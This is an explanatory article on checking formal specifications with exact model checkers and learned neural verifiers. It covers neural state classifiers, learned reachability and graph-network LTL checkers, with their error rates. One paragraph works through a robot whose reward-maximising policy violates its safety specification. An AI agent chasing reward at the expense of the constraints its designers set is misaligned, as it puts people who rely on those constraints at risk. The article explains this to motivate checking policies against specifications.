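# Neural networks as checkers of formal specifications, and the limits of learned verifiers

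## What does it mean to check a formal specification?

A formal specification describes, in logical notation, what a system must do. Model checking uses an exact algorithm to decide whether every possible behaviour of a model of the system satisfies the specification. Edmund Clarke and Allen Emerson published the method in 1981, and Jean-Pierre Queille and Joseph Sifakis developed it independently, as Clarke and Lerda recount in *Model Checking* (2007). Model checking has been most successful in hardware. Soon after Intel recalled its Pentium processors over a design bug, researchers showed that formal verification could have caught the bug, and many chip makers have used model checking since.

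A model checker accounts for every behaviour of a system, whereas a test exercises only some of them. If a behaviour violates the specification, the checker returns it as a counterexample. Checking every behaviour can take a lot of computation. *Neural Model Checking* (Giacobbe, Kroening and colleagues, 2024) reports that checking even small circuit modules can take days or never finish, and that engineers often settle for checking a limited number of steps. Systems that contain a neural network are even harder to check. Researchers have therefore trained other networks to help with the checking, and how far these learned verifiers can be trusted depends on which part of the exact procedure they replace.

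### Systems, runs and policies

The usual model is a transition system, which has a set of states, some of them initial, and a set of transitions between them. Each state has a label that lists the basic facts true there. Clarke and Lerda use an alarm clock with four states: off, on, ringing and snoozed. A transition leads from ringing to snoozed, but none leads from on to snoozed, because nobody can snooze an alarm that is not ringing. A run is an infinite sequence of states that begins in an initial state and follows the transitions. Runs are infinite because circuits, protocols and controllers have no natural last step.

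A transition system records which transitions are possible but not how likely they are. A Markov chain gives each state a probability of moving to each possible next state, and these probabilities sum to one. A Markov decision process, or MDP, adds a choice of actions. In each state *s* an agent has one or more actions, each action *a* leads to each next state *s′* with probability *T*(*s*, *a*, *s′*), and each state has a reward. Makarova and Abbas (2025), in *Deontically Constrained Policy Improvement in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, call MDPs the most common model in machine learning for decisions under uncertainty. A policy π is a rule that picks one action in every state. Fixing a policy turns the MDP into a Markov chain in which the probability of moving from *s* to *s′* is *T*(*s*, π(*s*), *s′*).

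In an invented example, a robot at a fork has two actions. The short way leads to the goal with probability 0.9 and into a pit with probability 0.1. The long way leads to the goal with probability 0.6, into the pit with probability 0.02, and back to the fork with probability 0.38. The robot's probability of reaching the goal depends on its policy, so the MDP alone determines only the highest and lowest values over all policies. Fixing a policy gives a Markov chain, in which that probability has a single value.

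### Formulas about time and chance

Linear temporal logic (LTL) describes single runs of a system. It adds a few operators to the ordinary logical connectives: X ("at the next step"), F ("eventually"), G ("always") and U ("until"). A system satisfies an LTL formula if every one of its runs does. A person can read the resulting specifications aloud. The two below that are about software agents come from *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a survey of ways to verify agents that run on large language models (LLMs).

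| Formula | Read aloud |
|---|---|
| G ¬(ring ∧ snooze) | The clock is never ringing and snoozed at once. |
| G (¬auth ⇒ ¬access) | Whenever the agent lacks authentication, it does not access the data. |
| G (tool_call ⇒ X verify_output) | A check of the output comes immediately after every tool call. |
| ¬pit U goal | The robot reaches the goal, and stays out of the pit until it does. |
| G F zero | At every point, a zero is still to come: zero recurs for ever. |
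| F G ¬zero | From some point on, there is never a zero again. |

Other logics quantify over the possible futures of a state. For example, they can state that some run of the alarm clock reaches "snoozed" without ringing first, which is false. Probabilistic computation tree logic (PCTL) replaces "some run" and "all runs" with a bound on probability. The formula P≥0.95(¬pit U goal) means that, with probability at least 0.95, the robot reaches the goal without falling into the pit. PCTL can also limit the number of steps, as in "within ten steps". Makarova and Abbas concede that a threshold such as 0.5 can look arbitrary, but say that engineers often derive thresholds from the failure rates of components.

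The robot example can be checked by hand. Under the policy that takes the short way, the probability is 0.9, so the formula fails. Under the policy that takes the long way, the unknown probability *x* satisfies *x* = 0.6 + 0.38*x*, because a robot that returns to the fork faces the same odds again. Solving this gives *x* of about 0.968, so the formula holds. An exact tool solves the same kind of equations for large chains, with one equation per state.

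Maximising reward can lead an agent to violate a specification. A reinforcement learning agent seeks the policy with the highest expected sum of rewards, usually with a discount factor γ that multiplies a reward by γ for every step of delay. If the robot receives a single reward of 10 for reaching the goal and γ is 0.8, the expected discounted reward is 0.8 × 0.9 × 10 = 7.2 for the short way and about 6.9 for the long way. The agent therefore takes the short way, which violates the formula. This is one reason to check a learned policy against a specification rather than rely on its reward.

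Specifications also divide by what a violation looks like. A safety property requires that nothing bad ever happens, and any violation shows up after finitely many steps: the moment the agent reads data without authentication, the harm is on record. A liveness property requires that something good eventually happens, and no finite record can refute it. After a million steps without a zero, a zero may still come. Giacobbe and colleagues note that every temporal specification is a combination of safety and liveness. (Usage varies. Dantas and colleagues call any temporal formula about an agent's actions a "safety property".)

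### A counter, checked by hand

Suppose a counter runs 3, 2, 1, 0 and then resets to 3. The specification G F zero means that the counter reaches zero infinitely often. This is a liveness property, so watching the counter for any finite time cannot settle whether it holds. The example is a smaller version of a circuit that Giacobbe and colleagues use, a buffer controller that must become full infinitely often and empty infinitely often.

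The standard method turns the question round. Instead of confirming that all runs are good, it searches for one bad run, and a bad run is one that satisfies the negated formula, F G ¬zero. An algorithm translates that formula into a Büchi automaton, a finite machine that reads infinite runs and accepts a run if it can pass through an accepting state infinitely often. Here two states suffice:

- *q₀*, the start. The automaton can stay here whatever the counter shows. If the counter shows anything but zero, it may also move to *q₁*.
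- *q₁*, the accepting state. The automaton stays here as long as the counter shows anything but zero. On a zero it has no move, and the attempt dies.

Moving to *q₁* means guessing that no further zero will come. There is a point in the run where this guess is correct if and only if the run eventually stops reaching zero.

The next step is to build the product, which runs the counter and the automaton side by side. Each state of the product pairs a counter state with an automaton state, and the table lists the moves out of every pair.

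| Counter shows | Automaton in *q₀* | Automaton in *q₁* |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | to (2, *q₀*) or (2, *q₁*) | no run arrives here |
| 2 | to (1, *q₀*) or (1, *q₁*) | to (1, *q₁*) |
| 1 | to (0, *q₀*) or (0, *q₁*) | to (0, *q₁*) |
| 0 | to (3, *q₀*) | no move |

The last step is to search for a loop that contains an accepting pair. Clarke and Lerda describe this as two nested searches. The outer search explores the product from the initial pair, (3, *q₀*), and whenever it reaches an accepting pair, an inner search tests whether that pair can reach itself. From (2, *q₁*), the only path goes to (1, *q₁*) and then to (0, *q₁*), where it ends. Of the seven reachable pairs, only the four with *q₀* form a loop, and *q₀* is not accepting. So no infinite run satisfies the negated formula, and the counter satisfies G F zero.

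If a fault lets the counter stay at 1 instead of moving to 0, the pair (1, *q₁*) gains a transition to itself, which the inner search finds at once. The counterexample is 3, 2, and then 1 forever. Such counterexamples always consist of a finite stretch that leads into a cycle, a shape that the tutorial *Hybrid Automata for Formal Modeling and Verification of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2015) calls a lasso. A finite search can therefore refute a liveness property, even though no finite run can.

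### State explosion

The main difficulty is the number of states, which doubles with every bit added to the system's variables. Ten 32-bit registers allow 2³²⁰ combinations, about 10⁹⁶. The automaton for the negated formula can also grow exponentially with the formula's length, and taking the product multiplies the two sizes. *OCTAL* (Mukherjee and Yin, 2023) gives a small example, the formula *a* U ¬*b*, in which the product has three times as many states as either the system or the automaton, and six times as many transitions. Researchers call this growth the state explosion problem.

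Decades of work have reduced the state explosion problem without eliminating it. Symbolic model checkers represent a whole set of states as one Boolean function, stored in a compact graph called a binary decision diagram, and operate on that graph instead of on individual states. Clarke and Lerda point out that for some functions the graph itself is exponentially large. Bounded model checking uses a solver to look for a counterexample of length *k*, then tries greater lengths. It is good at finding bugs, but to prove there are none it must reach a length at which any violation would already have produced a counterexample. The known bounds on that length are often too large to be practical.

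Checking is even harder for a learned policy with continuous inputs, because there are infinitely many states. A policy network that steers a vehicle takes in positions, speeds and angles as real numbers, so an algorithm that enumerates states would never terminate. Some infinite systems can be reduced to finite ones. In a timed automaton, a finite machine with clocks that all run at the same rate, large groups of clock readings lead to the same behaviour, so a checker can treat each group as one state. Hybrid systems, which mix discrete modes with continuous motion, allow no such grouping in general, and the 2015 tutorial proves that no algorithm can decide LTL for all of them. A trained network does not provide a grouping either, since two nearby inputs may produce different actions and the weights contain no list of where the action changes. Dividing each of six inputs into a hundred intervals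 would produce 10¹² cells, and testing one point in a cell would not establish how the network behaves in the rest of it.

Software agents built on LLMs are also hard to verify, because their state includes memory and the history of tool calls. Dantas and colleagues judge that current verifiers can handle plans of 5 to 30 actions in a bounded environment, but that no existing approach can handle plans of 50 to 500 or more actions in open-ended settings.

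### False passes and false alarms

An inexact method can make two kinds of error. A false pass is a verdict of "satisfied" when the system violates the specification, and a false alarm is a verdict of "violated" when the specification holds. A sound method never gives a false pass. A complete method always reaches a verdict and never gives a false alarm. Either property is easy to achieve alone, since a program that always answers "violated" is sound and one that always answers "satisfied" is complete.

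On a finite system, the automata method is both sound and complete, given enough time and memory. Bounded checking is incomplete. Any counterexample it finds is real, but finding none up to length *k* doesn't rule out a violation in a longer run. Treating that result as proof that the system satisfies the specification makes the method unsound.

The two errors are seldom equally harmful. A false alarm wastes an engineer's time or makes a robot stop unnecessarily, though many false alarms can make real faults easy to miss. A false pass approves something that violates the specification.

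The definitions depend on what counts as a violation. Meyer's essay *Soundness and completeness*, which also ran in Communications of the ACM, uses the example of dead code, the parts of a program that never execute. An optimising compiler looks for dead code, while a style checker treats it as a fault, so an error that is harmless in one tool makes the other unsound.

Papers on learned verifiers also use the word "positive" in opposite senses. Mukherjee and Yin label a system 1 if it satisfies its formula, so a false positive in their results is a false pass. In *Neural State Classification for Hybrid Systems*, Phan, Paoletti and colleagues (2018) call a state positive if the system can get from it to a given region, typically an unsafe one, within a time limit. A false pass is then a false negative, and they work to eliminate false negatives to make the classifier more conservative. A low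 false-negative rate would therefore mean few missed dangers in Phan and colleagues' paper, but few needless alarms in Mukherjee and Yin's.

### Verdict or certificate

A neural network can be used at two points in this procedure. Mukherjee and Yin combine the system and the formula into a single graph, feed it to a network, and take the output, 1 or 0, as the verdict. A network used this way is a learned checker. The user doesn't have to build the product or run the search, but no later step catches a wrong output.

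Giacobbe and colleagues train a neural network to produce a certificate, a function over states that proves the specification if it meets certain conditions everywhere. An exact solver, not the network, then checks that those conditions hold on every transition of the model. If training goes badly, the solver rejects the certificate and the user gets no answer. A bad certificate can pass only if the solver is faulty.

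## How is a network trained to recognise the unsafe states of one system?

The simplest kind of learned checker handles one system and one specification. It takes a state of that system as input and predicts whether the state can lead to failure. Phan, Grosu and colleagues trained such networks for three benchmark systems in *How to Learn a Model Checker* (2017), and believed they were the first to use machine learning for model checking in this way. In 2018 Phan and colleagues extended the method to six systems, including a nondeterministic one.

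### The state classification problem

All six systems are hybrid automata, which have a finite set of modes and a set of real-valued variables. In each mode, differential equations (the flow) determine how the variables change, and an invariant limits the values they may take. A transition between modes has a guard, which is the condition for taking it, and a reset, which gives the variables new values.

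The smallest benchmark is a model of a nerve cell with one mode and two variables, the voltage *v* and a quantity *u* that pulls the voltage down:

d*v*/d*t* = 0.04*v*² + 5*v* + 180 − *u*

d*u*/d*t* = 0.02(0.2*v* − *u*)

When *v* reaches 30, the cell fires, which resets *v* to −65 and raises *u* by 8. The specification requires that the voltage never drop below its resting range.

Time-bounded reachability is the problem of deciding whether a system that starts in state *s* can enter a set *U* of forbidden states within time *T*. Even with the time limit, no algorithm can solve this problem for hybrid automata in general, so the available tools give approximate answers. A state is unsafe if the system can reach *U* from it within time *T*, and the state classification problem is to find the function that correctly labels every state as safe or unsafe.

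Ordinary model checking only determines whether any initial state is unsafe. Phan and colleagues wanted labels for all the other states too, because a disturbance can push a system far from its initial states, and because a monitor running alongside the system has to classify the system's current state, whatever it is. The monitor has little time to do this, and their networks take about a millisecond per state.

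### Choosing and labelling the examples

Training requires a set of correctly labelled states, which can be sampled in several ways. Uniform sampling gives every state an equal chance of being chosen. If few states are unsafe, a uniform sample contains too few of them for the network to learn from. Balanced sampling avoids this by drawing equal numbers of safe and unsafe states. Dynamics-aware sampling simulates runs from the initial states and draws each state in proportion to how often those runs visit it, which suits a network that will monitor a working system.

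The labels come from an oracle, which for nonlinear hybrid automata is dReal, a solver for formulas over the real numbers. It first tries to prove that no run from *s* reaches *U*, which would make *s* safe. If that fails, it tries to prove that some run does. Both attempts can fail, because dReal works to a chosen numerical precision. Phan and colleagues planned to label such states unsafe, but the case never came up.

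A deterministic system has only one run from each state, so a simulator can follow that run and check whether it enters *U*. This is quicker but doesn't prove that the label is correct. In the 2017 version, a run counted as unsafe only if it was inside *U* at one of the simulator's time steps, so a state whose run entered *U* only briefly between two steps would have been labelled "safe". The 2018 simulator looks for the moment when the run crosses into *U*.

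Balanced sampling needs a supply of unsafe states, and Phan and colleagues generate them by running the system backwards. The reverse automaton has the same modes, variables and invariants, but its flows have the opposite sign and its jumps go the other way. In the nerve cell, firing sets *v* to −65 whatever its value was before, so the reverse jump leads from −65 to any voltage of 30 or more, and lowers *u* by 8. Phan and colleagues prove that every reverse run corresponds to a forward run. A random walk that starts in *U* and goes backwards for at most time *T* therefore visits only unsafe states, and no solver has to label them. The method fails in practice if a reset is too hard to invert.

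### Training and results

The main network has three hidden layers of ten neurons each, which comes to 261 weights and biases for the nerve cell. Training on 20,000 samples took 2 to 19 seconds. The network outputs a score between 0 and 1, and a score of at least 0.5 means "unsafe". The table gives the 2018 results for uniform sampling, measured on 10,000 test states.

| System | Forbidden states | Time bound | Accuracy | False passes, as a share of all samples |
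|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nerve cell | voltage below resting range | 20 | 99.81% | 0.10% |
| Pendulum on a cart | more than 45° from vertical | 5 | 99.98% | 0 |
| Quadcopter | altitude zero or below | 15 | 99.83% | 0.10% |
| Cruise control | 1 m/s or more below set speed | 10 | 99.95% | 0.01% |
| Engine fuel control | air-fuel ratio over 50% off target | 1 | 96.68% | 1.28% |
| Helicopter | altitude zero or below | 5 | 98.49% | 0.84% |

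The last two systems needed far more data. With a million training samples, accuracy rose to 99.25% for the fuel controller and 99.92% for the helicopter, which has 29 variables. The 2018 paper's headline results, an accuracy of 99.25% to 99.98% and a false-negative rate of at most 0.0033, are for the best classifier for each system, including those trained on the larger sets.

Some of the benchmarks are also easy. A crude classifier that copies the label of the nearest training example scored 97.0% on the nerve cell and about 99.5% or better on the pendulum, the quadcopter and the cruise control. It scored only 71% on the fuel controller and 67% on the helicopter, so those two benchmarks provide most of the evidence for using neural networks.

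The scores depend on which states the test contains. When Phan and colleagues added dynamics-aware samples to the training data and tested only on states that the system tends to visit, accuracy on the fuel controller reached 100%, presumably because it seldom enters the states that are hard to classify. Accuracy on the cruise control fell from 99.95% to 99.14%, which means about seventeen times as many errors.

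One network can also cover a family of similar systems if the constants of the model become extra inputs. When one or two constants of the nerve cell model varied by up to 50% either way, accuracy stayed at 99.7% or above, but with three to five it fell to about 98%. Phan and colleagues trained all of these networks on 110,000 samples, and they suggest that the cases with more varying constants need more samples, because the input space grows exponentially with the number of such constants. A longer time bound can also reduce accuracy. In the 2017 experiments, accuracy on the quadcopter held steady up to a bound of 16 and then dropped by about two percentage points by 20, while the other two systems showed no such decline.

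Phan and colleagues found in 2017 that the errors cluster along the border between safe and unsafe states. They divided the state spaces of the pendulum and the nerve cell into 400 regions each, tested 10,000 states in every region, and found no errors in most regions. Errors near the border still matter because any run of a deterministic system that starts safe and later fails must cross it, when the failure comes within time *T*. If a monitor queries the network continually, a false pass near the border may only delay the warning, but if someone queries it only once, such as before a launch, no later query can correct the mistake.

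### What the false-negative rate measures

In both papers, the false-negative rate is the number of false passes divided by the number of all test samples, including safe ones, so it understates the probability that the network misses an unsafe state. If 500 of 10,000 samples are unsafe, a rate of 0.0033 means that the network passed 33 of those 500, or 6.6%. A program that labels every state safe would have a false-negative rate of 0.05 on the same samples and an accuracy of 95%.

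The correction is large only where unsafe states are rare. In the uniform test sets of 2017, 12.5% of the pendulum's states were unsafe, 54.7% of the nerve cell's and 72.2% of the quadcopter's. The share of unsafe states missed is therefore eight times the published rate for the pendulum, but less than twice that rate for the other two. The main network missed less than 0.2% of unsafe states for both the nerve cell and the quadcopter.

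For the same two systems, the 2017 and 2018 papers report identical accuracies for five types of classifier, but with the false-negative and false-positive rates exchanged. One of the papers probably has its columns swapped. The discrepancy hardly matters for the main network, whose two rates are nearly equal. But for the support vector machine, an older type of classifier, the rate of false passes on the quadcopter is either 0.69% or 1.98%, depending on which paper is correct.

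### Trading false passes for false alarms

The easiest way to reduce false passes is to lower the threshold, so that a smaller score counts as "unsafe". For the nerve cell, a threshold of 0.32 halved the false-negative rate to 0.0005 and lowered accuracy by 0.02 percentage points. A threshold of 0.06 removed every false pass in the test set and lowered accuracy by 0.37 points. In 2017 Phan and colleagues picked thresholds by inspecting curves drawn from the test samples, so results obtained that way somewhat overstate performance.

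The other remedy is to retrain the network on its own mistakes, which in 2017 came from fresh random samples. For the nerve cell, Phan and colleagues retrained the network over nine rounds, using 31 missed states, and then tested it on another 10,000 states it had never seen. False passes fell from 13 to none, but false alarms rose from 9 to 71.

The 2018 version uses a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly varies and recombines the best candidates found so far, to search for states where the network's score *F*(*s*) differs most from the true label *b*(*s*). Phan and colleagues keep the false passes, retrain the network on them and search again, until the search finds none. They prove that this method, which they call falsification-guided adaptation, converges to zero false passes with high probability. The proof assumes that the retrained network fits every unsafe training example and that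 the search always finds a false pass if one exists, and they admit that both are hard to guarantee.

For the nerve cell, the quadcopter and the helicopter, the loop brought the false-negative rate on the test set to zero within five to ten rounds. For the fuel controller, the search kept finding about 70 false negatives per round. After 150 rounds, the false-negative rate had fallen only from 0.33% to 0.15% (the 0.0015 in the paper's tuned results), while the false-alarm rate had risen from 0.48% to 2.89%, about thirteen new false alarms for each false negative removed.

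### Learned reachability in 2025 and 2026

More recent work on learned reachability often needs no labelled examples. It treats safety as a game in which a controller steers away from the forbidden states and a disturbance pushes towards them. Let *g*(*x*) be positive outside the forbidden region and zero or negative inside it. The value *V*(*τ*, *x*) is the lowest *g* that the system reaches within time *τ* from state *x* when both sides play optimally. If *V*(*τ*, *x*) is zero or less, the disturbance can force a failure by time *τ*.

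The value satisfies the Hamilton-Jacobi-Isaacs differential equation. Classical solvers compute it on a grid, which becomes unmanageable as the number of variables grows. DeepReach, a method from 2021, instead trains a network to satisfy the equation at randomly drawn points. It penalises errors in both directions equally, so training does not favour false alarms over false passes.

*ConDR* (Givens, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) builds that preference into the training. The network computes *g*(*x*) minus a positive amount, so its estimate can never exceed *g*(*x*). The estimate must also satisfy *r* ≤ 0, where *r* = ∂*V*/∂*τ* − *H* and *H* is the rate at which the value changes under the best control and the worst disturbance. An estimate that meets both conditions everywhere, and equals *g* when no time remains, never exceeds the true value, so it gives no false passes. Training aims for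 *r* ≤ −*ε* to leave room for error. A further term penalises estimates that are lower than necessary, because without it the network learned to classify every state as unsafe.

Givens and colleagues tested the method on two aircraft avoiding a collision, described by either three or six variables. Their error rates are calculated separately for unsafe and safe states, so they cannot be compared directly with the 2018 figures. With three variables, the network missed 0.09% of unsafe states, against 0.22% for DeepReach. With six, it missed 0.06%, against 1.23%. It raised more false alarms than DeepReach, on 0.71% of safe states against 0.59% with three variables, and on 0.65% against 0.32% with six. The trained network still violated the conditions at 1% to 3% of sampled points, so the guarantee covers the ideal solution and not the network. *Certified Approximate Reachability (CARe)* (2025)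 seeks a formal bound on the error of such networks.

A low error rate did not always prevent collisions. In simulated flights, one aircraft flew straight until the network's value for its state fell to zero, then took the evasive action derived from the same network. The network therefore had to steer the aircraft as well as recognise unsafe states. With three variables and a simple pursuer, the collision rate fell from 17.8% without the network to zero. With six variables and a learned adversary, it fell only from 16.0% to 7.8%, although a reference solution had confirmed that every flight started in a safe state.

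Other recent monitors handle systems that behave randomly. *Conformal Predictive Monitoring for Multi-Modal Scenarios* (2025) uses generative models to predict how well a stochastic system will meet a temporal specification, and gives statistical guarantees for its predictions. *Learning Robust Markov Models for Safe Runtime Monitoring* (2026) learns a probabilistic model of the system and derives the monitor from it. These monitors were more accurate and more cautious than the alternatives, especially those that don't use a model.

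Learned reachability has also been applied to much larger systems. *Gradient-Free Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Scalable Safety-Critical Control* (Feng, Sahin and colleagues, 2026) avoids computing the gradient of the value, which is hard to learn accurately. Instead, it simulates one step with each control at its upper and lower limits and compares the values of the resulting states. On a benchmark with 80 variables and a known exact solution, the network labelled 2.1% of the unsafe states as safe, about the same as an extended version of DeepReach.

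An experiment by Feng and colleagues shows how much the error rate depends on the denominator. Two cars must pass each other at a bottleneck, and every starting state is safe by construction. The network classified all of these states as safe, but the learned driving failed in 286 of 100,000 simulated runs. Feng and colleagues divide the number of missed failures by the number of failed runs, which gives an error rate of 100%. Dividing by all runs, as the 2018 paper does, would give 0.29%.

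They also trained a network for model racing cars that takes an overhead image of the track as part of its input. On simulated tracks it had not been trained on, a car using the network as a safety filter had no collisions, while a car with the same controller but no filter crashed in 48% of trials. After they trained the network further on smaller tracks, a physical car using it completed ten laps of a new track without a collision. Without the filter, the car had three collisions in its first lap. The network can handle a new track because the image shows the track's layout, but the type of car and the specification stay the same.

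## Can one network check any formula against any system?

Each network in the previous section works for one specification, so checking a different one means training again. A more general learned checker takes both a system and a formula as input and predicts whether the system satisfies the formula. Once trained, it could in principle replace the model checker on every problem that fits its input format. OCTAL, by Mukherjee and Yin, is such a checker for LTL.

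### From a system and a formula to one graph

The exact method multiplies the size of the system by the size of the automaton for the negated formula. OCTAL instead joins the system and the formula into a single graph whose size is roughly the sum of their sizes. One example is the counter that runs 3, 2, 1, 0 and resets, together with the formula G F zero.

Mukherjee and Yin describe a system as a Büchi automaton with labels on its transitions. Every state and every transition becomes a node of the graph. Links join each transition to the state it leaves and the state it enters, so the graph is bipartite, meaning that no link joins two states or two transitions. The counter's four states and four transitions become eight nodes with eight links. The transition out of 0 has the label "zero", and the other three have the label "not zero".

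OCTAL first pushes every negation in the formula down to the variables, so ¬(*a* U *b*) becomes ¬*a* R ¬*b*, where R ("release") is the counterpart of U under negation. It then turns the formula into a tree with operators at the inner nodes and variables at the leaves, so G F zero becomes a chain of three nodes. Finally, it links each leaf to every transition whose label contains the same variable, negated or not. In the example, the leaf "zero" links to all four transitions, because each is labeled "zero" or "not zero".

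Every node starts as a list of 66 numbers. These encode whether the node stands for one of 26 letters, a negated letter or an operator, whether a state is initial or accepting, and which states a transition connects. A graph neural network with three layers then updates the lists, and each layer computes a node's new list from its old one and those of its neighbours. The network averages the final lists over all nodes, and a small ordinary network turns the average into 1 ("satisfied") or 0 ("violated"). After three layers, information has travelled at most three links, even if the system contains longer loops. There are also theoretical limits on what such networks can tell apart.

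The encoding's 66 numbers also don't show which side of an operator a variable is on. Unless the code adds this information, OCTAL receives the same graph for *a* U *b* and *b* U *a*, so it must give both formulas the same verdict on any system. The two formulas mean different things in LTL, so when a system satisfies only one of them, one verdict must be wrong.

### Two meanings of "satisfied"

Mukherjee and Yin built their test systems from LTL formulas, not from models of hardware or software. They took random formulas and formulas from RERS, an annual verification competition, and converted each into an automaton with an exact tool called LTL3BA. Each system therefore represents a formula ψ, and it satisfies a specification φ exactly when ψ implies φ. The systems made from random formulas have at most 95 states, and those from RERS have at most 21.

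In the general scenario, each specification appears with four systems. One allows exactly the runs that the specification allows. Another allows only some of those runs, a relation Mukherjee and Yin call strict implication. The correct verdict for these two systems is "satisfied". The other two allow runs that the specification forbids.

The special scenario counts a system as satisfying the specification only if the two are equivalent, so a system that obeys it but does not show every behavior the specification allows counts as a violation. Model checking in the usual sense would accept such a system.

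| Test set | Scenario | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | "Violated" pairs that the network passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SynthGen (random formulas) | general | 77.96% | 85.37% | 67.51% | 11.6% |
| RERSGen (competition formulas) | general | 89.48% | 89.63% | 89.37% | 10.3% |
| SynthSpec (random formulas) | special | 95.37% | 94.57% | 96.30% | 5.5% |
| RERSSpec (competition formulas) | special | 96.19% | 95.52% | 96.94% | 4.5% |

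Precision is the share of "satisfied" verdicts that are correct, and recall is the share of satisfying pairs that the network labels "satisfied". The last column can be calculated from precision and recall because half of the pairs are violations. A larger share of violations would lower precision.

On SynthGen, the network raised a false alarm on 32.5% of the satisfying pairs. Mukherjee and Yin found that all the misclassified pairs were strict implications, in which the system satisfies its specification without being equivalent to it. Since strict implications make up half of the satisfying pairs, the network must have missed about 65% of them, although it recognised equivalence reliably.

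In engineering, a real system normally has many details that its specification leaves open. The alarm clock satisfies G ¬(ring ∧ snooze), for example, but so do many systems that behave nothing like an alarm clock. The 95% to 96% in the special scenario is therefore weak evidence that OCTAL could check real systems.

The RERSGen figures come from a network trained on random formulas of up to 80 symbols and tested on RERS formulas of at most 39. A network trained on RERS formulas and tested on random ones reached 75.34% accuracy and 60.59% recall. Mukherjee and Yin take this as a sign that OCTAL generalises, since a network trained on random formulas did only slightly better on the random test formulas. It also means that the random formulas are harder whichever set the network is trained on.

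### What the earlier versions learned

High accuracy can also come from a shortcut in the data. Mukherjee and Rompf (2021), in *A GNN Based Approach to LTL Model Checking*, trained OCTAL's predecessor on 5,000 pairs labelled "satisfied" and 5,000 labelled "violated", with a tenth held out for testing. Test accuracy fell from 98% when the "violated" pairs all used the same formula to 94% with 100 different formulas, 75% with 500, and 57% with 5,000, which is not much better than guessing. Training accuracy stayed above 90% throughout. The likely reason is that a network can memorise a few formulas that always go with "violated" and ignore the system. Mukherjee and Rompf call the poor results on varied data a major drawback for safety-critical use.

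Their encoding was also flawed because it listed a formula's symbols from left to right without brackets. As a result, (*a* U *b*) ∧ *c* and *a* U (*b* ∧ *c*) produced the same list, contradicting the paper's proof that no two formulas do. OCTAL's tree distinguishes these two formulas.

A 2022 version of OCTAL, by Mukherjee, Yin and two colleagues, included a test in which they removed a share of the transitions from each automaton and labelled the result "violated". (This label makes sense only if "satisfied" means equivalent, because removing runs from a system cannot make it break a formula that all its runs obeyed.) Accuracy was 83.6% with 30% of the transitions removed and 79.4% with half removed, against 96.6% on the ordinary test with the same formulas. The researchers expected changes below 30% to be very hard to detect, because the two graphs become too similar, but considered such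 small changes uncommon in practice.

Real faults are often that small. The faulty counter in the first section, which can stay at 1 forever, has one more transition than the correct one. In OCTAL's graph, this transition adds one node and two links (one to state 1 and one to the leaf "zero"), and it changes the correct verdict from "satisfied" to "violated". In a system with thousands of transitions, one extra node would hardly change the average that OCTAL uses to reach its verdict.

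### How much time the network saves

On SynthGen, LTL3BA took 1,154 seconds for the whole set and Spot, another exact tool, took 171. Mukherjee and Yin report that OCTAL gave its verdicts in 3.3 seconds, which is 351 times faster than LTL3BA and 52 times faster than Spot. But building the graphs took another 100 seconds, which reduced OCTAL's advantage to 11 times over LTL3BA and 1.7 times over Spot. On RERSGen it was about twice as fast as LTL3BA and 1.6 times as fast as Spot. Mukherjee and Yin had not optimised the graph construction and expect to speed it up.

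The predecessor's advertised speed-up of 17 times comes from an odd comparison. Mukherjee and Rompf report that LTL3BA took about two hours for one pair with a very long formula, while their network took seven minutes for 10,000 pairs, and 17 is the ratio of those times. The network averaged about 42 milliseconds per pair, so it was far more than 17 times faster on the longest formulas but barely faster on formulas shorter than 50 symbols, which took LTL3BA about 50 milliseconds.

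Mukherjee and Yin kept only the Synth formulas that LTL3BA could handle within two minutes, so none was beyond the exact tools. A learned checker would be most useful on problems where exact tools never finish, but the oracle cannot supply labels for those problems, so nobody can directly measure the checker's accuracy on them.

Mukherjee and Yin suggest OCTAL as a quick first check during software development, not as a replacement for exact checkers. An exact tool would then check selected cases and find a counterexample after a "violated" verdict. Rechecking only the "violated" verdicts would remove the false alarms but miss every false pass.

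### Evidence in the form of a run

A network can also return an answer that an exact procedure can test. In *Teaching Temporal Logics to Neural Networks*, Hahn, Kreber and colleagues (2020) trained a Transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, to read an LTL formula and write a run that satisfies it. The run is a lasso, like the counterexample for the faulty counter.

Checking such a run takes little work, and the check is the same whether the run came from a solver, a network or a guess. One example is the faulty counter's run 3, 2, and then 1 forever, checked against the formula F G ¬zero. The run has three distinct positions, and a checker can fill in the truth values from the smallest part of the formula upwards. The part ¬zero is true at all three positions. G ¬zero is true at the repeating position, because nothing else comes after it, and so it is true at the two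 earlier positions too. F G ¬zero is then true at the start of the run. To confirm that the run is a counterexample, the checker must also verify that the system has its three transitions: 3 to 2, 2 to 1, and 1 to itself.

A bare verdict of "satisfied" or "violated" includes no evidence to check. "Satisfied" is a claim about every run, so the only way to confirm it is to repeat the model checking. "Violated" implies that some run breaks the specification, but someone still has to find that run. The two verdicts also need different kinds of evidence, because a single run can prove a violation but not that a system satisfies its specification.

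Hahn and colleagues generated 1.66 million formulas by combining patterns common in practice, and used Spot to find a satisfying run for each. The Transformer wrote a correct run for 96.8% of formulas it had not seen. Only 69.1% of its answers were identical to Spot's, so in more than a quarter of cases it found a different run that was also correct. This is evidence that the network had learned something about what the formulas mean, and not only how to imitate the solver.

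The network also handled longer formulas fairly well. The training formulas had at most 126 symbols. Hahn and colleagues collected 5,704 formulas of up to 254 symbols on which Spot had failed to finish within a minute. The Transformer found a correct run for 83% of them, taking 15 seconds on average. In a separate experiment with random formulas, accuracy was 98.5% on those of up to 35 symbols and 92.2% on those of 35 to 50. Accuracy on longer formulas dropped sharply unless the input included each symbol's position in the formula's tree, rather than only its position in the line of text.

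Changing the kind of formula reduced performance more than changing its length. A network trained on random formulas found correct runs for only 24.7% of the pattern formulas, although the formulas in both sets were of similar length, and a network trained on pattern formulas found correct runs for 38.5% of the random ones. All the networks also failed on a short handwritten formula with four overlapping "until" conditions, the construction that also makes LTL hard for exact solvers.

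Hahn and colleagues trained their network only on formulas that at least one run satisfies, and it always outputs a run. If that run does not satisfy the formula, the formula may be contradictory or the network may have failed to find a correct run. A model checker built on this method could therefore find bugs but could never show that a system has none.

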